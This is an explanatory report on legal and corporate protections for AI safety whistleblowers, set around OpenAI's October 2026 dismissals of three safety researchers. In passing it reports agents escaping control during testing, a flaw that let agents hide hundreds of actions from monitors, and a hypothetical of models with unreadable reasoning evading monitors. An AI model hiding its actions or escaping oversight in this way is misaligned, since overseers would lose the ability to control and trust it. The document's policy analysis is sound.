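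Four kinds of evidence would help to answer the main question, which is whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee who did the same things but had never criticised the company.

| Evidence | Suggests rule enforcement | Suggests retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A document names the rule, the information and the breach | The reasons are vague, change over time or exist only by word of mouth |
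| Treatment of similar breaches | Uncritical colleagues who did the same also lost their jobs | Those colleagues received a warning, or nothing |
| Timing | The company acted soon after discovering the breach | It tolerated the breach until the employee criticised it |
| Independent review | Someone who does not answer to the executives saw the evidence and agreed | The reviewer found that the evidence did not support the stated reason |

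The researchers say OpenAI gave them nothing in writing. Korbak said the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. Balesni said he heard in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Both later said that OpenAI's leaders had also cited disappearing messages. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

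A company has good reasons not to publish its evidence against a former employee, such as protecting colleagues who gave evidence, avoiding a lawsuit or keeping the disputed information secret. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken. These reasons are much weaker when the dismissed employee is the one asking. Balesni already knows what he told Greenblatt, so OpenAI could have identified the information in a private letter to him at little risk.

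Written reasons would also put the company's account on record at the time of the dismissal. Without that record, a company could look for a better justification after its first one was criticised. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did this or had several reasons from the start and released them gradually. A written reason would not necessarily favour the employee. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly what he had done wrong, and people still disagree about whether it justified dismissing him.

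Evidence about similar breaches would be most useful, and only OpenAI has it. Korbak says disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If so, other OpenAI employees have probably used them with outsiders, and the company could say how it treated those employees. It could also say what happened to the other people its security team interviewed about the leak.

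Even with that information, the small number of people would limit any conclusion. Suppose investigators interviewed twelve employees, six of them known critics, and the company then dismissed three, all critics. Even if criticism had no influence on the choice, there would be about a 9% chance that all three were critics. Safety researchers who work with outside groups also have more opportunities to break a rule on outside contact, which would raise that chance. A fair comparison therefore needs people who committed the same breach, ideally including someone in sales or product who discussed sensitive information with an outsider.

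The timing fits both explanations. OpenAI dismissed the researchers within about a month of The Information's story, as one would expect if it was responding to a leak. But all three had also been campaigning that summer for things that could slow the company down or expose it to scrutiny. Korbak had said publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone.

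OpenAI could point out that it had tolerated all this until the leak investigation. The researchers could answer that OpenAI used the investigation as an excuse to dismiss them. A record of when executives first discussed the dismissals would help decide between these accounts. If the discussion began before anyone had looked at the phones, OpenAI's version would be hard to believe.

The timing in Wang's case is harder for OpenAI to explain. If she is right that she reported her unwanted access nearly a year earlier, the company knew about the weakness and did not fix it. It may have discovered something new in September, but it has not said what. Her signature on the July letter is weak evidence of a motive on its own, because more than a thousand other people also signed it.

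### Who could review the dismissals

OpenAI's board could commission an independent review of these dismissals, but staff would need to trust it with what they know. In March 2024 an investigation cleared Altman to return to the board. According to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer, that investigation gave employees no way to share relevant information confidentially. A review with the same defect would not hear from staff who feared being dismissed themselves.

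METR is badly placed to judge the case despite its knowledge of OpenAI, because it now employs Greenblatt and the dispute is partly about conversations with METR. It declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman eleven sets of questions and requested a reply by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was serious enough for them to lose their jobs. Constantin reports that they also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight is in place.

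The members also asked in their letter whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. A company that denies ever doing so can simply answer no. The members would learn more by asking how many employees had broken the same information rules and kept their jobs.

A company can ignore a letter more easily than a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce documents or testimony. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will be able to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A committee could then subpoena the investigation file if its members considered the case important enough.

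California's experience suggests that even a subpoena may not produce a quick answer. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which it blames on a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But the state did learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

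These are one side's allegations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court could eventually order the company to hand over more material. Internal messages about the pressure to ship models would be useful background to the dismissals, but they would not show whether Balesni, Korbak or Wang mishandled information.

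### Testimony about a chilling effect

The three researchers say their dismissals have frightened former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Wang warned OpenAI's staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She also said people inside the company were spreading vague rumours to discredit the three.

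This is testimony from people in a dispute with OpenAI, who have not said how many colleagues they heard from. Those colleagues were probably friends or fellow safety researchers, and therefore more worried than most. But the fears are plausible, because an employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it. Phone checks could add to the worry, because a personal phone may hold messages to a lawyer, journalist or regulator.

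Mowshowitz noticed that no current OpenAI employees had commented publicly. Some may have been afraid, but others may have known more about the case and agreed with the company, or followed the usual advice not to discuss a colleague's dismissal. Their silence is therefore weak evidence for either side.

Similar complaints predate this case. Some months after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Because he had already left, some of what he knew may have been second-hand. If he was right, some staff were already cautious before October 2026, and any later survey would have to separate the effect of the dismissals from the earlier problem.

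OpenAI and its evaluators could test the testimony by using their records to count how many employees contacted METR or Redwood Research, and how many safety concerns staff raised internally, each month before and after the dismissals. A fall in both would support Korbak, unless OpenAI had given its staff less work to do with outsiders. The type of concern also matters, because employees might keep reporting small faults but stop raising problems that could delay a launch.

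## Legal protection for disclosing AI risks

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. American law mostly protects people who report that their employer has broken a law. It gives much less protection to people who report dangers that no law forbids, including many that worry AI researchers.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that users could trick its new model into planning devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with rivals, the company adds weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, and doubt that an employee who confidentially reported it to a government agency would have any recourse if the company then dismissed them.

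The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and other federal laws protect workers in particular industries, such as railway staff who report hazardous conditions. An AI researcher's protection therefore depends heavily on where they work and what they report.

### California's SB 53

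In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law with whistleblower rules written for frontier AI companies. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 indirectly helps every employee of these companies by giving the companies new legal duties. California already protected employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager, and that protection now covers reports that a company has broken these duties. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about those risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections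 in SB 53* explains, an employee who thinks the company has made a misleading safety claim can now tell the state's attorney general with legal protection.

When the company has broken no law, the rules protect only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

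A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person would not count, however much damage it did. It also worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can calculate the likely harm from a new AI risk precisely enough to know whether it passes the threshold.

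A covered employee can report such a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. The law, reproduced by FindLaw, also forbids contracts that prevent these reports. LawAI thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and the list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee first has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if the employee had never spoken. Whether OpenAI would have done so is the main question about the researchers it dismissed in October 2026, and a court applying this rule would expect the company to answer it. A judge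 can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and has to consider the chilling effect on other staff in making that decision.

Large developers also have to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. But LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished them.

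The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. An employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat, because the company may have to pay damages and the employee's legal fees.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened the safeguards critics wanted. Earlier drafts included contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law covers only employees. AI companies often use contractors to test their models, so the law excludes some of the people most likely to find a problem.

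Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the narrow definition of a covered employee, but LawAI thinks the wording could include most people whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps all information security staff. Courts will probably have to decide. SB 53 gives some protection to people who report violations, but almost none to a contractor or a researcher outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law.

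### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the New York Labor Law, already protects more people than SB 53 does. Section 740 covers current and former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports of anything they reasonably believe to be illegal or to pose "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the danger threatens fewer than fifty people.

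Employees in New York can report to a supervisor or a public body, including regulators, law enforcement and legislators. Before going to a public body, they normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer, with exceptions such as imminent and serious danger. An employee who wins a retaliation claim can get their job back, lost pay and, if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages.

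Illinois, which also has a frontier AI law, amended its general Whistleblower Act, effective January 2025. The amended act protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, either to a government agency or inside the company. Illinois now looks like an exception to the general pattern of states protecting only reports of legal violations, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only one.

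Most of the largest AI companies are based in California, however, and a researcher who lives and works there cannot normally rely on another state's law. Someone in OpenAI's New York office may therefore be better protected than a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same danger.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. On the same day, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the act's rules on general-purpose AI models, so reporting such a breach can now lead to a fine.

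The directive covers many more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report. LawAI considers SB 53's omission of relatives important because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

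A person who reports needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. They can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason. They can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time (normally three months), or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

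The directive does not protect people who report a danger that breaks no rule, but it treats acts that defeat a rule's purpose as breaches, and it covers reports of breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which can include loss of control. A company that ignored such a risk might therefore be breaking the law even if the act does not prohibit the model's design.

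The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report and answer follow-up questions anonymously, in any official EU language. For about the first eight months, the directive did not yet cover reports about the AI Act as such, so anonymity was often users' main protection. Anonymity remains important for staff in California, who can report to the AI Office but may find it hard to enforce European protection in an American court if their employer dismisses them under a Californian contract.

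Google DeepMind's staff in London can rely on British law, which has never required whistleblowers to identify a law that has been broken. Since 1999, it has protected workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. They can tell their employer or an official on an approved list, which includes members of Parliament. They can also tell a journalist or another outsider under stricter conditions, including that they don't act for personal gain and that going outside is reasonable in the circumstances.

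### Securities law and trade secrets

Rule 21F-17 of the SEC, the American financial regulator, forbids anyone to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to it. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to do so, to prevent a report. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required staff to give up any whistleblower award. The SEC doesn't need to show that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting.

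In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, alleging that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and required them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and pointed to the changes it had already made to its exit papers. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint.

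The SEC also pays whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. They can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Between 2012 and mid-2025, the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. But in its 2025 financial year it awarded only $60 million, far less than in previous years. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) adds that the SEC has made enforcing Rule 21F-17 a lower priority.

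These rules are of limited use to a safety researcher because they concern investors. They cover a dangerous test result only if the company has misled investors, for example by assuring them that it could monitor its models when its own tests showed otherwise. Investors who buy shares from a private company's employees are also entitled to honest information.

People who report suspected fraud to the SEC have federal protection against retaliation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection does not cover people who complain only to their employer. Another federal law, Sarbanes-Oxley, does protect internal reports at listed companies such as Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent. But the report has to concern matters like securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

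A company can also sue someone for revealing its trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This lets an employee give evidence of fraud to an official even if it contains the company's most valuable secret. But the immunity does not cover a warning about a danger that involves no suspected violation.

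### The proposed federal protection

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to fill these gaps. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would protect three kinds of report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI,
- a security weakness that could let someone steal an advanced AI system,
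- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The second of these would have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about protecting OpenAI's secrets from spies. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. They could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the federal attorney general, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act.

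An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no decision within 180 days, they could take the company to federal court and ask for a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract could take away these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

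The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, so judges have already interpreted it. One case concerned Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police who had told a newspaper that a shortage of officers was endangering the public. A federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and ruled in her favour in 2010. The danger she described was far below SB 53's threshold of fifty deaths or serious injuries.

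An AI researcher could find this test harder to meet when the danger is still a prediction. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill would probably not cover fears of "highly speculative future harms". A researcher who can name a model, a planned release date and a failed test has a much stronger case than one who thinks the whole field is moving in a dangerous direction.

### Objections to the bill

The main objection on behalf of companies is that an employee with a grudge could use a broad whistleblower law to give trade secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill protects only reports made to officials or inside the company. This limit answers most of the worry about competitors, but information could still leak because the bill lets employees tell any member of Congress and does not require the recipient to keep the information secret.

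Companies might also object to the cost. The bill only requires them not to retaliate, and Bullock and Arnold point out that even some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation welcomed the similar rules proposed in SB 53. Companies would still have to defend themselves against employees who are wrong. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' laboratory game, automatically protecting anyone who made a report greatly increased false accusations. The bill protects only employees who reasonably believe what they report, which should exclude invented complaints but still protect honest mistakes.

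Other critics think the bill is too weak. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to pass it without the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that these words would force an employee to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

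The burden may be lighter than they suggest, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Another possible benefit of the words is that they discourage reports to the government about problems the company is already fixing. But if nobody in charge knows about a danger yet, the company has not failed to respond to it, so it could argue that the first warning to a manager has no protection. Removing the words only for internal reports would solve this problem and keep the benefit.

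Gitau and colleagues also want to protect outside evaluators. An evaluator's employee might discover that an AI company had reported test results selectively, but the bill as written would probably not protect that employee, because the AI company does not employ or pay them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to an unreleased AI system under a written agreement. This extension would have a precedent in American law, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

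The bill does not protect people who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if official channels had failed or the danger was imminent and serious, much as the EU does. Federal employees in the United States can already take some kinds of information to the press, as Chambers did, although Gitau and colleagues describe direct disclosure to the public as unprecedented there. A stronger argument against giving employees of AI companies this right is that a journalist may publish a dangerous method or a trade secret.

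The bill may also leave a gap on pay. It provides for twice the lost "back pay" but does not specify whether this includes shares. According to Gitau and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic report median total pay of about $557,000, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer on that pay who wins a case after two years without work would receive about $2.2 million if shares are included, and roughly half that if they are not.

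| | Typical engineer | Highly paid researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly salary | $278,500 | $400,000 |
| Yearly shares | $278,500 | $3 million |
| Total lost in two years | $1.1 million | $6.8 million |
| Twice the lost salary | $1.1 million | $1.6 million |

If the share price has not risen, doubling the salary happens to replace everything the typical engineer lost. The researcher, whose pay is hypothetical, would still be $5.2 million short. A court could award the rest as compensation, but Gitau and colleagues say that American courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, and they want the bill to mention shares explicitly. That change would matter most to senior staff, who often know most about a company's dangers.

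They also propose a rule like the SEC's against contracts that discourage reporting. The bill would make such a contract unenforceable against a whistleblower, but an employee who does not know this may obey it anyway. OpenAI's old exit agreement shows that a threat can work without going to court. They would also treat the withdrawal of a foreign employee's visa sponsorship as retaliation and let the employee stay in the country while the case continues.

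### Progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the health committee's chairman to support it. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry, but the bill could still stall if Congress doesn't make time for it.

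In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft law in the House, also contained whistleblower protections.

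In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This fast procedure skips the usual debate and recorded vote, but any senator can block it. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's bills this way that week. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November.

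*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was also still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, so the amendment could still become law. Much of the attention had moved to restrictions on selling AI chips to China. If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and won a House seat in November, may be one of them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists whistleblower protection among his plans.

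Congress could also change state protections through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would shift regulation of the matters covered by the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws to the federal level. Employees in California could still report breaches of the new federal duties, because the state's general law protects reports about federal violations. The bill's wording would determine whether they kept SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that break no law. By November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

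### An example: a design that hides a model's reasoning

Suppose that a researcher honestly believes, on reasonable grounds, that her company's new design will make a model's reasoning unreadable, so that nobody could notice if the model planned something dangerous. The company has broken no law. The table shows whether each law would protect her if it applied to her job.

| Law | Her manager | A regulator | An outside evaluator | A journalist |
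|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | On the same conditions | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, usually after telling her employer | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if she suspects a breach of EU rules or their purpose | On the same condition | No | On the same condition, and usually as a last resort |
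| British law | Yes, if someone's safety is likely to be in danger | Yes, if the regulator is on the approved list for the subject | Only under strict conditions | Only under strict conditions |
| US securities law | No | No | No | No |
| Proposed federal act | Uncertain until the company has had a chance to respond | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the response was inadequate | No | No |

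The "Yes" in the table still depends on whether she can persuade a court that unreadable reasoning is a real danger. Her company could reply that the design is safe because the company can monitor the model in other ways. On Chambers's three questions, she could show that the harm might be serious, but would struggle to show how likely it was or when it might happen. Evidence that a prototype had already evaded its monitors would help her much more than a general argument about the design.

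All the American laws give the weakest protection to an employee who discloses a risk to an evaluator, though an evaluator may understand her concern better than a regulator would. If her company has authorised her to talk to an evaluator, she can rely on that permission, but no statute protects her if the company later says she exceeded it. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were in a dispute of this kind.

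An employee in California would have much stronger legal protection if her company had promised, in the safety plan that SB 53 requires it to publish, to keep its models' reasoning readable. Breaking that promise could violate the law. She could then be protected for reporting it to her manager or the attorney general, even if she were not a covered employee and did not predict fifty casualties. Whether the law protects her can therefore depend on what the company promised, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the promises vague.

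She would also have to be careful about how much she disclosed. If she suspected that the company had broken its published plan, the trade-secret immunity would let her describe the design to an official in confidence. If she suspected no violation, the immunity would not apply, so she would be safer describing the danger and the test results without explaining how the model works. The proposed federal act might not solve this problem, because it protects only "lawful" disclosures and does not mention trade secrets. A court might decide that Congress could not have meant to protect a warning but punish the evidence for it, but she would have to decide what to disclose before any court had ruled on the question.

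## Internal reporting channels and outside evaluators

Employees without legal protection have to rely on their company's promises. Frontier AI companies have internal channels for staff to report concerns, and some now also let outside evaluators look for problems directly.

### What companies reveal about their reporting channels

Before using a channel, an employee would want to know whether it covers a danger that breaks no law, who will read her report, whether that person answers to the executive she is worried about, and whether she can appeal. A contractor would first have to find out whether the company lets contractors use it.

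In July 2025, outsiders could rarely check AI companies' internal reporting systems. The AI Whistleblower Initiative reported in *Call on AI Companies* (2025) that five of the six companies it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had published its policy, but only after the dispute over its exit agreements. All six claimed to have internal channels and protection from retaliation, but none of the major companies published data on how well its system worked.

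That count predates OpenAI's new whistleblower policy, Anthropic's similar steps, and SB 53's requirement that large developers give some safety staff an anonymous reporting channel.

Some of the rules are public. In March 2024 OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, a wider group than SB 53 covers. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing severe risks that it has since rewritten, Anthropic let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff could report the officer's own conduct to members of the board, and the officer had to update the board on substantial cases. Because the process was for breaches of the policy, it did not clearly cover dangers that Anthropic had failed to foresee when writing it. The officer at the time was also one of Anthropic's founders and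 had a large financial interest in the company's success.

The Initiative asks companies for two levels of openness. The first is to publish the whole policy, including whom it protects, what counts as wrongdoing, who investigates and how long they may take. The second is to publish results, such as the number of reports received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, and independent audits.

The Initiative argues that companies have no business reason to hide their whistleblowing policies, since these contain no trade secrets. This is convincing, although a company's lawyers may worry that staff will hold it to whatever it publishes. Staff would benefit from this because, as the Initiative points out, someone who reports a breach of the company's own safety policy may have no legal protection unless the company grants her rights she can enforce in court. SB 53 has since narrowed this gap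 for staff at large developers in California.

The number of reports would need careful interpretation. If a company with 5,000 staff receives two reports in a year, it may have few problems or a reporting channel that nobody trusts. It would help to know how many employees could explain how the channel works, and how many of those who used it later complained of retaliation.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also encourages companies to publish their whistleblower policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the code's examples of a healthy risk culture include posting the policy on the company's website and reminding workers of it every year.

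The Institute's safety index assesses the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies, but it cannot do so neutrally when a company keeps its policy secret. It also records how companies have treated critics. The table summarises the index's entries from late 2025.

| Company | What the Institute recorded |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024; no known incident since mid-2025 |
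| OpenAI | Resignations over safety and the dispute over exit agreements; no known incident since mid-2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Repeated conflicts with staff who raised ethical or scientific objections; a lawsuit by a former Google Cloud director who says his supervisor blacklisted him |
| Meta | Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses that the US labour board ruled illegal; a legal order stopping a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from disparaging the company |
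| xAI | A leak about a project that asked more than 200 employees to film their faces to train its Grok model |

Few of these entries are about dangerous AI. The Google Cloud director had complained about a supervisor's misconduct, including drunkenness at work, and the xAI leak concerned privacy. The record also depends on what reaches the press, so "no known incident" may mean that a company treats its critics well or that its critics keep quiet. OpenAI's entry soon went out of date because in January 2026 the company dismissed the vice-president who had opposed its "adult mode", though it denied that the two were connected.

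### How an evaluator can bring out a finding

An internal channel depends on an employee reporting a problem. An outside evaluator can find the problem in the company's records, question staff as part of an agreed review and publish the result under its own name, so no employee has to contradict the company in public.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed its early warning threshold. An employee who said this publicly might have lost her job, whereas METR mainly risked not being invited back. However, the review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, so its warning came late.

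Evaluators still depend on employees to tell them where to look. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This kind of permission protects employees better than an unwritten custom.

Privacy also matters when staff speak to evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports METR's proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that companies and evaluators have also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators while they work. Such an observer could prevent theft, but an employee is unlikely to criticise her manager's decisions in front of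 a colleague.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

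UA.News describes the three excluded subjects as things that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. This would be a much milder restriction than the one CNA describes, because METR could study the architecture but not publish it. CNA's description fits better with Anthropic's instructions to its staff not to share model architectures with METR.

Excluding privileged information is normal, since a company that shows legal advice to outsiders could lose the right to keep it confidential. But the exclusion could also hide a safety finding if employees routinely involved lawyers in discussing bad results. The documents about Meta's research show why an evaluator might worry about this. Anthropic could reduce the problem by giving METR the underlying test results even when it withholds the lawyers' comments on them.

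Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators, CNA reports. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. METR is in the third, with similar rights to publish but far more access than any other evaluator. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable review. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

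The heavily redacted report on AI research that METR published in November is a poor guide to how Anthropic will use its power to redact under the October agreement, because the report did not result from that agreement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work had begun well before the agreement and was separate from it, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In an earlier review, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by its models were "justified on balance" and that the public version marked them accurately.

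### OpenAI's pilot and the November agreements

OpenAI gave outsiders unusually deep access in the summer of 2026 but let them tell the public little. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices it issued them never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

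The evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended.

METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that they could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not tell whether the summary was complete. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

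The summary came out while companies and evaluators were arguing over who should control publication. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed direction.

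The Indian Express reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. But Reuters had seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it may be able to block findings without a formal right to approve reports.

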